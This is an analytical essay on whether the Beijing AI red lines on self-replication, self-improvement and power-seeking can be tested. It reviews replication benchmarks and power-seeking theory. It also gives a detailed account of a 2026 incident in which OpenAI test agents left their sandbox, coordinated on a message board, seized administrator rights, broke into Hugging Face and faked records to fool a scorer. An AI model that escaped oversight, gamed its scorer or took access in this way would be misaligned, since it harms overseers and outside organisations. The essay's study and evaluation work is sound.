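In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that instead test the separate skills an AI would need to replicate on the open internet. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require of new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

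The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to get a copy running and to keep their access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a similar pattern for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on other tasks.

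The institute describes the tasks as simplified versions of real actions, and it doesn't think current models would succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence and undetected. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), published when the report came out in December 2025, also stressed that these were controlled tests.

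To replicate, a system must complete all four stages, so it fails more often overall than at any single stage. Suppose it completes each stage 60% of the time, and success at one stage doesn't affect the next. It would then complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If each copy made ten attempts, it would produce 1.3 new copies on average, and the population would grow. If defenders noticed the failures and shut each copy down after its third attempt, the average would fall to about 0.4 and the population would die out. These figures are invented, since the institute's 60% is an average over tasks and not a rate for each stage. But they suggest that the danger depends as much on how quickly people detect and remove copies as on the model's skill.

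The Fudan follow-up and RepliBench seem to contradict each other: the first found that a third of systems could replicate, while the second tests skills that models of early 2025 mostly lacked at the later stages of replication. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of both studies. Three of them separately judged whether each study measures the ability it is meant to measure, covers all of it, and applies in real conditions. They considered the Fudan follow-up weak evidence that systems can replicate and RepliBench weak evidence that they can't. Because the two studies point in opposite directions, they rated the case for autonomous replication as "speculative". They also noted that neither study shows sustained replication past realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading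 detection.

I would be less even-handed. The Fudan researchers tested whether models could copy themselves completely under easy conditions, and the institute tested the separate steps under harder ones, so both results can be right. The review also stopped searching for studies in August 2025, before the institute published the rise to 60%.

### The tests of 2026

Newer models have since made whole copies under somewhat harder conditions. In May 2026 Palisade Research reported that AI agents had copied models onto other computers without human help, in a test network with deliberately weak security. According to *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, a report by the Croatian news site tportal, one of Alibaba's larger Qwen models made working copies of itself in 19% of attempts and a smaller one in 33%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's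 GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were installing a Qwen model because their own files are not public.

Neither red line covers an agent that spreads a model weaker than itself. Such an agent has not copied itself or created a system "of similar or greater abilities". A very capable agent could therefore fill thousands of computers with less capable helpers without violating the Beijing wording.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the results would look far less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring. He also said the size of the files would make replication very conspicuous, since each new copy would send 100 gigabytes through the company's network. An expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication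 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the most powerful models could not feasibly replicate at present for the same reason.

Size is less of a barrier to copying small models, which Anthropic studied next. In its most recent results, published on 12 October 2026, it concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap household devices with an internet connection. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the experiments. A model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware. The researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes, where it produced a fragment of a word about every two and a half seconds. They also built a sealed-off network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, where GLM-5.2, an open-weight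 model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, completed the full copying cycle and reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

Anthropic acknowledges that the tests had considerable limits. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the tests showed no self-replication and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. His first objection has merit. The Fudan team's definition requires a copy to have the same functions as the original and survive without it, and a system that depends on a separate server to direct it does not meet that definition.

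The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic expects such models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Its researchers call this a rough estimate.

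As of autumn 2026, models can make working copies of themselves in test environments that leave out many real defences, but no published test shows a model doing so and surviving against people who are trying to stop it. Whether a system is "able to" replicate depends on which test a treaty adopts. Eleven models that anyone could download by early 2025 had already crossed the line on the Fudan test, and no government can recall them. Perhaps none of them would cross it on a test with realistic defences. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades systems on levels of replication and persistence rather than passing or failing them. Negotiators could pick a level on such a scale, which would be somewhat arbitrary but would give every examiner the same rule.

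### Self-improvement with a signature

Self-improvement is harder to test for, because AI companies already do much of what the red line describes, with full approval. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

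These are the company's own figures, and they measure code, which is only part of research. An engineer who decides what to build and has Claude write it still makes the important choice. Jungco (2026) notes in *Anthropic Warning* that AI systems are not yet building their own successors, although they do a growing share of the coding, debugging and research at AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic is concerned that AI may soon be able to advance itself without human involvement.

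AI systems could take over most of the work of developing their successors without breaching the Beijing red line. At one company, for example, AI systems might write a tenth of the code for the next model, while people choose the experiments, read the results and decide when to train. A year later, the systems write nearly all the code and propose the experiments. After another year, they also run and interpret the experiments and recommend when to start training. At every stage, a manager signs the plan and engineers keep the computers running. The company therefore always has explicit human approval and assistance, as the line requires, even though people end up contributing little beyond the signature.

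Human review can weaken even if everyone in this company acts in good faith. If AI systems submit a thousand changes a day and one person reviews them in an eight-hour shift, each change gets less than half a minute. The reviewer could ask for more time, but the company might then fall behind a competitor whose reviewer doesn't. The reviewer may also be less able than the systems to judge whether a change is sound, and may come to approve whatever the systems recommend because they have usually been right.

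A services-only world would face the same difficulty, because Drexler expects AI services to become very capable through AI research that services carry out. Banning all AI work on new AI would block that research. Requiring only approval would allow it, but would also let a company with approval use the same services to build a general agent.

### The trouble with "approval"

A replication rule could be workable if it did not depend on approval. It might forbid developers to release any AI system that can, in a standard test, set up a working copy on a machine that the system's operator cannot switch off. An examiner could run that test without asking what anyone had authorised. The rule would still allow the Monday-morning copies and the sub-agents on the developer's servers, and it would apply to a criminal's model as much as to a company's. Negotiators could also extend it to agents that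 install other models. They would still have to agree on how realistic the test should be and what to do about models whose weights are already public. These questions are hard, but they concern things that people can define and measure.

Self-improvement has no such solution, because only approval separates the work the red line permits from the work it forbids. A benchmark could define the vague word "significantly", but it couldn't test approval, which depends on people and organisations. A signature looks the same whether the signatory studied the plan for a week or glanced at it. To make approval testable, a treaty would have to specify who may approve, what they must check, and what counts as being free to refuse. Employees are a poor choice of approver if their company would lose its lead by waiting.

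The civil-society groups that asked in September 2026 for limits on self-improvement, even where a company approves it, avoid the word. So they need a measure of how much of the research AI has taken over, and a threshold at which the limit applies. They could start with a number such as the share of code that AI writes.

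## The red line on power-seeking and the incidents of 2026

An AI system can gain control over its surroundings without copying itself, for example by acquiring a password, a larger budget or the help of other systems. The Beijing scientists wrote a separate red line for this, published by IDAIS, under which no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at another company, and we can use the records to test what this red line would forbid in practice.

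### Conduct and the word "unduly"

Under three of the Beijing lines, including those on replication and cyberattacks, no AI system should "be able to" do certain things. The line on power-seeking prohibits only taking certain actions. It therefore allows a developer to build an agent that could take over a company's network, as long as the agent never tries.

This difference makes sense, because a ban on the ability to gain power would cover nearly every useful agent. An agent that can write a persuasive email or find a fault in a program could use either skill to gain influence or access. The drawback is that compliance then depends on the agent's propensity to seek power, which is much harder to test than its capability.

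The words "take actions to" also seem to cover attempts. An agent that tries to make itself an administrator and fails has still acted to increase its power.

The word "unduly" is harder to interpret. The drug company's agent increases its power every week in ways that its employer wants. It signs up a hospital, obtains a larger advertising budget and persuades a regulator to accept its data. To call any of this undue, we need a baseline of permitted power. The simplest baseline is whatever the company has allowed, such as spending two million euros but not three. But under that baseline, nothing the agent does is undue if a careless company allows everything.

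The needs of the task are a second possible baseline. If a job needs 500 euros of computing and the agent rents 50,000 euros' worth, the excess is undue even if the account permits it. This baseline works well for a bounded job such as drafting a trial plan, but hardly works for "bring the drug to market", because almost any extra resource might help. Neither baseline covers an agent that has full permission and ends up controlling every trial site in the country by signing one lawful contract after another.

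### A mathematical definition of power

AI researchers have a formal definition of power, which might seem to offer a way out. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They describe the world as a set of states and the agent's actions as moves from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number for how good it is. The power of a state is then:

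POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is one possible reward function. The average runs over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth 81%.
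- V*(s) is the total reward, discounted in this way, that the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted perfectly for the goal R.
- R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over it.
- (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, so that a longer future does not by itself count as more power.

Suppose the drug agent can move to any of three permanent outcomes: the drug goes on sale, the company licenses it to a competitor, or the trials continue. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw each outcome's reward at random between 0 and 1 and get 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. A perfect agent moves to the second outcome and stays there. With γ at 0.9, it collects 0.9 × 0.9 at the first step, 0.81 × 0.9 at the second, and so on, which adds up to 8.1. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, the reward of the best outcome. Any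 other draw also gives the reward of its best outcome, so the power of the state is the average of the highest of three random numbers.

With n outcomes, the highest number averages n/(n + 1), because the chance that all n numbers fall below a value x is xⁿ. A state with one outcome scores 1/2, a state with two scores 2/3 and a state with three scores 3/4. Each further outcome adds less than the one before, and a state with ten scores about 0.91.

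Once switched off, the agent can only stay off. Suppose it can either accept being switched off or carry on towards the three outcomes. If we draw the rewards for these four endings at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up should carry on in three cases out of four.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with a certain symmetry, in which one choice leads to a copy of everything the other choice offers, plus more. In such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this symmetry. The theorem assumes that the agent pursues its goal perfectly, but not that it has human-like ambition. This matters because some researchers had dismissed fears of power-seeking as a habit of imagining AI as human.

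### From the theorem to trained models

Real AI systems do not pursue goals perfectly, and developers do not choose those goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged the first limit and left it to later work to extend their theory to trained systems. They made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) built on that work in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Many different goals would have earned a system the same rewards in training, and they assume that it learns one of them. They prove that such a system, if it has to choose in a new situation between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, is likely to avoid shutdown. The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, including the important one that training leaves the system with a definite goal.

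*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises a related objection. The theorems assume an agent that maximises, or was trained to maximise, a sum of separate rewards for each moment. An agent whose goal concerns the whole course of events, such as keeping a promise, does not fit this assumption. The paper still finds some truth in the idea and offers several other definitions of power under which power is useful for many goals, to different degrees.

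The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical of the argument that power-seeking AI could threaten humanity's survival. He shows that the argument needs a strong version of Bostrom's claim that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. In his view, neither the informal arguments nor the theorems, including that of Turner and colleagues, establish that version. A weaker version could still hold, in which AI systems often find extra access useful and sometimes take it. A red line on power-seeking would be worth having even if only the weaker version were true.

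As a legal test, the formula fails for more practical reasons. To apply it, an examiner would have to list every state the agent could reach, which is impossible for an agent connected to the internet. The score also changes with the goals the examiner considers likely. For example, if the examiner assumes the agent values only being switched off, the formula gives the switched-off state the highest possible power.

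The formula also doesn't account for whether the agent had permission. Suppose the drug agent has ten lasting outcomes open to it. If its manager approves a bigger budget that opens ten more, its power rises from 0.91 to 0.95, though nobody has done anything wrong. If the agent instead steals a doctor's password, which opens one more outcome, its power rises only to 0.92. A red line should stop the theft, but the formula scores it well below the approved budget.

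### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specific weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI removed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in an isolated environment meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other.

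Many of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of them. The agents working on these tasks rarely gave up. Some found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server where they were allowed to install software, and from there they found a way onto the internet. They came across login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally made public. The agents expected Hugging Face to have material about the test.

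The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

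The agents divided the work among themselves. One inherited a file of notes from an earlier agent with the same task and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what was happening. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, and an internal team noticed this around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in the cyber test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, OpenAI discovered that they had made themselves its administrators. The company repaired the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July, before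 the leaders in charge of incident response had understood that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, which matches OpenAI's own chronology.

The table compares four episodes from that chronology. The column on the Beijing red lines is an interpretation, since no authority has ruled on any of the episodes.

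| Episode | What the agents gained | Beyond their permissions? | Motive that investigators found | Beijing line | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents in training, from 12 May | Shared information, and internet access by 26 May | Unclear for the messages, yes for the internet access | Finding files that their tasks required | Possibly power-seeking | An OpenAI team, after about two weeks |
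| Takeover of an internal software server, from 26 June | Administrator rights and a lasting account | Yes | Passing the cyber test | Power-seeking | OpenAI had an alert after one day and recognised the takeover after nine |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Control of servers, credentials, private code and data | Yes | Learning how the test was scored, and finding solutions | Cyberattack and power-seeking | Hugging Face cut off access by 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
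| OpenAI's research machines, 19 July | Administrator control of a group of machines | Yes | Probably passing the same kind of test | Power-seeking | OpenAI's monitoring, the same day |

In the last episode, the agents ran on a different unreleased model. They found signing keys and forging code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights. Agents can evidently pass power to others that start after they have stopped. In its cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

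Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such incidents. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of them as early as April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The tests were misconfigured, which complicates the question of permission. If a tester tells an agent to attack whatever it finds and accidentally leaves a real company within reach, the agent can follow its instructions and still break into that company's computers. Such a breach would not count as undue if the baseline were only the operator's instructions.

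According to the news site The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR also notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have improvised message boards, and it refers to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

### Which red lines did the agents cross?

The cyberattack line gives the clearest answer because it concerns ability. Under it, no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. Neither investigation reports a serious financial loss at Hugging Face. But one agent noted in its reasoning that it held a key with which it could delete or restart the company's running machines, and decided not to use it. An agent with such a key is able to cause serious harm, so the models behind the attack very probably crossed the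 line.

None of the agents crossed the line on self-replication. They left control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but those were ordinary scripts, and the models kept running at OpenAI. The replication tests in the previous section suggest that strong models could have gone further if they had had their own model files.

It is less clear whether the agents crossed the deception line, which forbids a system to consistently mislead its designers about its ability to cross the other lines. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to fake parts of it, in what appear to have been small trials. They aimed to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they meant to deceive people. But OpenAI uses ExploitGym to measure how dangerous its models are at cyberattack, so an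 agent that fakes a pass makes its designers believe it can do something it cannot. The line is not limited to deception that makes a system look safer. However, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, so the deception was probably not consistent, as the line requires.

The wording of the power-seeking clause creates two problems that its drafters may not have foreseen. First, it forbids an AI system to increase "its" power, but these agents mostly gave what they gained to others. An agent that finds a password and posts it on a board for 1,200 others increases their power more than its own. Second, the clause's reach depends on what counts as one AI system. If the agents together count as one, the clause easily covers these acts, but if each agent is a separate system, some of the most damaging acts fall outside it.

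The clause also mentions influence, and some agents had a lot of influence over others. Coordinators persuaded other agents to crash their own runs for the group's benefit and pressured those who hesitated. The drafters presumably meant influence over people. Whether influence over other AI systems counts will matter more as companies run larger groups of agents.

### Seeking power or finishing the task

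OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. The agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) reports a similar view from Adrien Carreira, an employee of Hugging Face, the target of the attack. Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that it had explored what it could do and behaved fairly cautiously.

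By METR's account, the agents instead attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so most of them had little need for the answers. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent that simply submitted the flag would have passed.

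To study motives, METR had AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They could give each agent several motives. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, 66 as interested more broadly in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. These figures are rough because METR did not check the classifications in detail and the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

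Several facts support the view that the agents were only trying to finish their tasks. The most active coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it found nothing there that helped with the test. When their stolen credentials stopped working on 13 July, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one told the others that the route no longer worked. The agents that volunteered for destructive experiments gave up their own futures, whereas the theorem would predict the opposite for an agent that pursues only its own goal.

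Other facts point towards power-seeking. The agents created lasting accounts and control tools, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform and cloud services without a clear idea of how these would help. One of the main coordinators justified the search by saying it might turn up something new and could "help broader ecosystem". METR concludes that the agents were motivated to increase the group's general capabilities.

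OpenAI's study of the model's training helps to explain this. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social-media post, but its tools offered no way to do so. It searched its surroundings, gained full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for this, and rewards make a behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

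The two readings are therefore more similar than they look. Turner and colleagues argued that agents would tend to acquire power because it is useful for most goals, not that they would want it for its own sake. That fairly describes an agent that takes over a machine to change the time on a post. The strongest evidence against a more alarming interpretation is that the agents showed little interest in keeping what they had gained once it stopped being useful. The incident supports the weaker version of the theory, in which agents take extra access when a task is hard, but provides little evidence about the stronger one, in which they accumulate power until people can no longer control them.

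The test conditions also affected how the agents behaved. OpenAI found that agents joined the message board more often the longer they were allowed to reason. No model had ever solved 22% of the test's tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use could reduce the rate at which models attacked systems outside their task by more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself. If they hold up, they support Drexler's idea of limiting the time and resources an AI system has for a job. But the agents' access was already limited, and those limits failed because the software enforcing them had faults that nobody knew about.

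### Should a red line depend on motive?

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate their most serious incidents and ask what "motives" drove the agents and how they arose. That is sensible for a developer who has to repair a model. If an agent breaks into servers because its task is impossible, the developer may need to give it better tasks, but if it does so to avoid being switched off, it needs a more drastic repair.

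A prohibition is different, because someone has to prove that the motive existed. Conditions for proving it were unusually good at Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning written out, the company's cooperation and roughly $400,000 worth of free computing, but they still could not say with confidence which motive came first. They also depended on OpenAI for access, and they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies affected some of their drafting decisions. An inspector facing a hostile company or a foreign government would have much less to work with.

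A rule about motive would also give developers a bad incentive. If a company were liable whenever its agent expressed a wish for power in its reasoning, the easiest remedy would be to train the model not to write such wishes down. That would lower the company's risk of prosecution but deprive investigators of their best evidence.

Motive also makes little difference to the victim. Hugging Face had to replace its credentials and rebuild trust in its systems whatever the agents were after. Its employee said the agent was not trying to break things, which is reassuring about its aims, but an agent with worse aims could have done great damage with the same access.

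Knowledge is easier to establish than motive. METR found that the agents often recognised in their reasoning that they were acting outside the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account because that would be social engineering, but most carried on. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Even so, a rule should not depend on knowledge either, because that would exempt a model too limited to notice that it had crossed a boundary.

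The alternative is to forbid the crossing itself. Such a rule might bar AI agents from using any computer, account or other resource without authorisation from whoever controls it, and hold the developer and operator responsible when an agent breaks the rule. An inspector would compare what the agent accessed with what it had permission to access, and both usually leave records.

The rule improves on "explicit human approval" in the replication line because permission has to come from the owner of the resource. A criminal can approve his own agent's break-in but cannot authorise it on the victim's behalf. Similarly, in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the tester's instruction could not give an agent permission to enter another organisation's systems. A password left in public view is not permission either.

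The rule covers the takeover of the internal server, the break-in at Hugging Face and the takeover of OpenAI's research machines, with no need to decide what counts as undue. It less clearly covers the first messages in May, which the agents wrote with credentials that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any weakness. They had permission to use the server, though only to install software. To cover these messages, the rule would have to limit the purpose of access as well as the access itself, and companies would have to write down purposes that they now leave unstated.

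Another difficulty is that attempts vary in severity. On 8 May an agent in training tried and failed to get onto the internet to open linked files that its spreadsheet task required. If every attempt of this kind crossed an international red line, large developers might cross it many times a week, and governments would soon stop treating a crossing as an emergency. States could reserve the red line for agents that get into someone else's systems, and require developers to report and investigate incidents inside their own. The takeover of 26 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would then have been a reportable incident.

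A rule on access would not cover everything the Beijing scientists wanted to prevent. An agent could become very powerful without unauthorized access to any system, by earning money honestly, renting more computers with its operator's consent and persuading officials with accurate arguments. The drug company's agent could gain control of every trial site in the country if each hospital agreed. Only a clause with a word like "unduly" could cover such agents, and somebody would still have to decide how much power is too much.

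## How a crossing could be detected

A rule that forbids AI agents to use resources without permission can be enforced only if someone can see what they used. OpenAI cooperated with the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, but anyone policing an international red line would need evidence from companies and states that have reasons to withhold it. The developer holds most of the evidence, visiting evaluators see part of it, and a foreign government may see little more than the data centers themselves.

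### What the developer has to show

At its Beijing meeting, IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers. It also wanted researchers to turn the red lines into concrete tests before AI systems had a meaningful chance of crossing them. Much of the testing would be automated, under human oversight, to keep pace with development. Nine months later, the Fudan researchers announced the first crossing, based on a test of their own. Governments still haven't agreed on a test.

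Testing is the simplest kind of evidence that the Beijing scientists would accept. Someone runs the system many times and counts the crossings. A quantitative guarantee states the risk as a number, such as one crossing in a million tasks, and gives an argument for that number. A proof shows that a crossing cannot happen if certain assumptions hold. Engineers can sometimes prove things about small programs, for example that the software enclosing the trial-plan service never opens a network connection, but nobody knows how to prove the equivalent for the behaviour of a model with billions of weights.

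The safety case that IDAIS proposed in Venice is a way to combine such evidence. Suppose a developer has to show that the drug company's agent won't make copies beyond the developer's reach. Its safety case might rely on three safeguards: the agent can't access its own weights, monitoring software would stop it from sending them out, and staff would find and delete any copy in time. If tests suggest that each safeguard fails once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, a copy would survive once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

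The figure is low mainly because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An agent that becomes administrator of the machine holding the weights may also be able to switch off its monitoring. One failure would then defeat two safeguards, and the figure would rise to one in ten thousand. OpenAI's agents did become administrators of an internal server.

IDAIS also wanted safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems to cover the company itself, including its incentives and who is responsible for what. That would have been relevant at OpenAI, whose staff let the test continue after an alert. Before release, independent auditors would check the developer's claims and have enough access to its staff, systems and records to do so. The Venice signatories also suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the one doctors and lawyers have.

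### What a clean test proves

If a tester gives the drug agent 300 separate jobs, each with a spare server within reach, and it never copies itself, it might still do so in use, and the tester would need to estimate how often.

Let p be the chance of a crossing in one run. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. We look for the value of p at which a clean series would be so lucky that it happens only 5% of the time:

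(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the agent crosses the line in no more than about 1% of runs, which could still mean about 100 crossings in 10,000 uses. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. If the agent crosses the line in one of them and the developer retrains it, the tester has to start the count again, because the retrained agent is a different system.

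A tester can feasibly run a short task 30,000 times. The drug company's agent is harder to test because it works for months. If one run lasts a month, 300 runs take 25 years of agent time. The tester can do the runs in parallel, but each needs realistic simulations of hospitals and regulators.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. OpenAI's agents were not independent, because they left messages for one another. A tester could have collected thousands of clean runs of single agents and learned little about what 1,200 of them would do with a shared message board. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results become more variable as testers move from a model to a system to many agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test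 results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

Tests of ability have a different weakness, which is that a system may fail only because the tester prompted it badly, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too soon. The Fudan researchers' more detailed prompts, for example, may explain why they got systems to copy themselves where OpenAI and Google had found little risk. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a system can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators are especially likely to underestimate ability because they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. To allow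 for underestimates, regulators would have to set the early-warning threshold for a red line on ability well below the line itself.

### Models that notice the test

A model can also pass a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. In one experimental OpenAI training run, reported in September 2025, the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The upper bound on how often the agent crosses the line in real use depends on how many tests the model recognises. If it recognises a fifth of 300 runs and doesn't cross the line in any of those, the other 240 still count, and the bound rises only from 1% to 1.25%. If it recognises 95% of them, only 15 runs count, and the agent could be crossing the line in up to 18% of real uses. Testers usually can't tell how many tests the model recognised, because they can count only the ones where it reveals this, for instance in its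 written reasoning.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, later showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. They also found that models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what users ask for as training goes on, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Such a model may behave well in a test because it expects a grade and behave differently when it does not expect one.

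When a system knows it is being tested, the test can cause crossings that would not happen in ordinary use, as well as hide ones that would. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because of a test's scorer. Watching the system in real work would help with both problems, but only the company that runs it can easily do that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an independent tester with nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to using such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

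As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, and the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible, at least with some evaluators.

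A week later Anthropic gave METR the closest thing so far to what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

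OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms of two of them with those of two Anthropic arrangements.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
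| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months, with staff whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and documents | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

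In the other two pilots, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the research company Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

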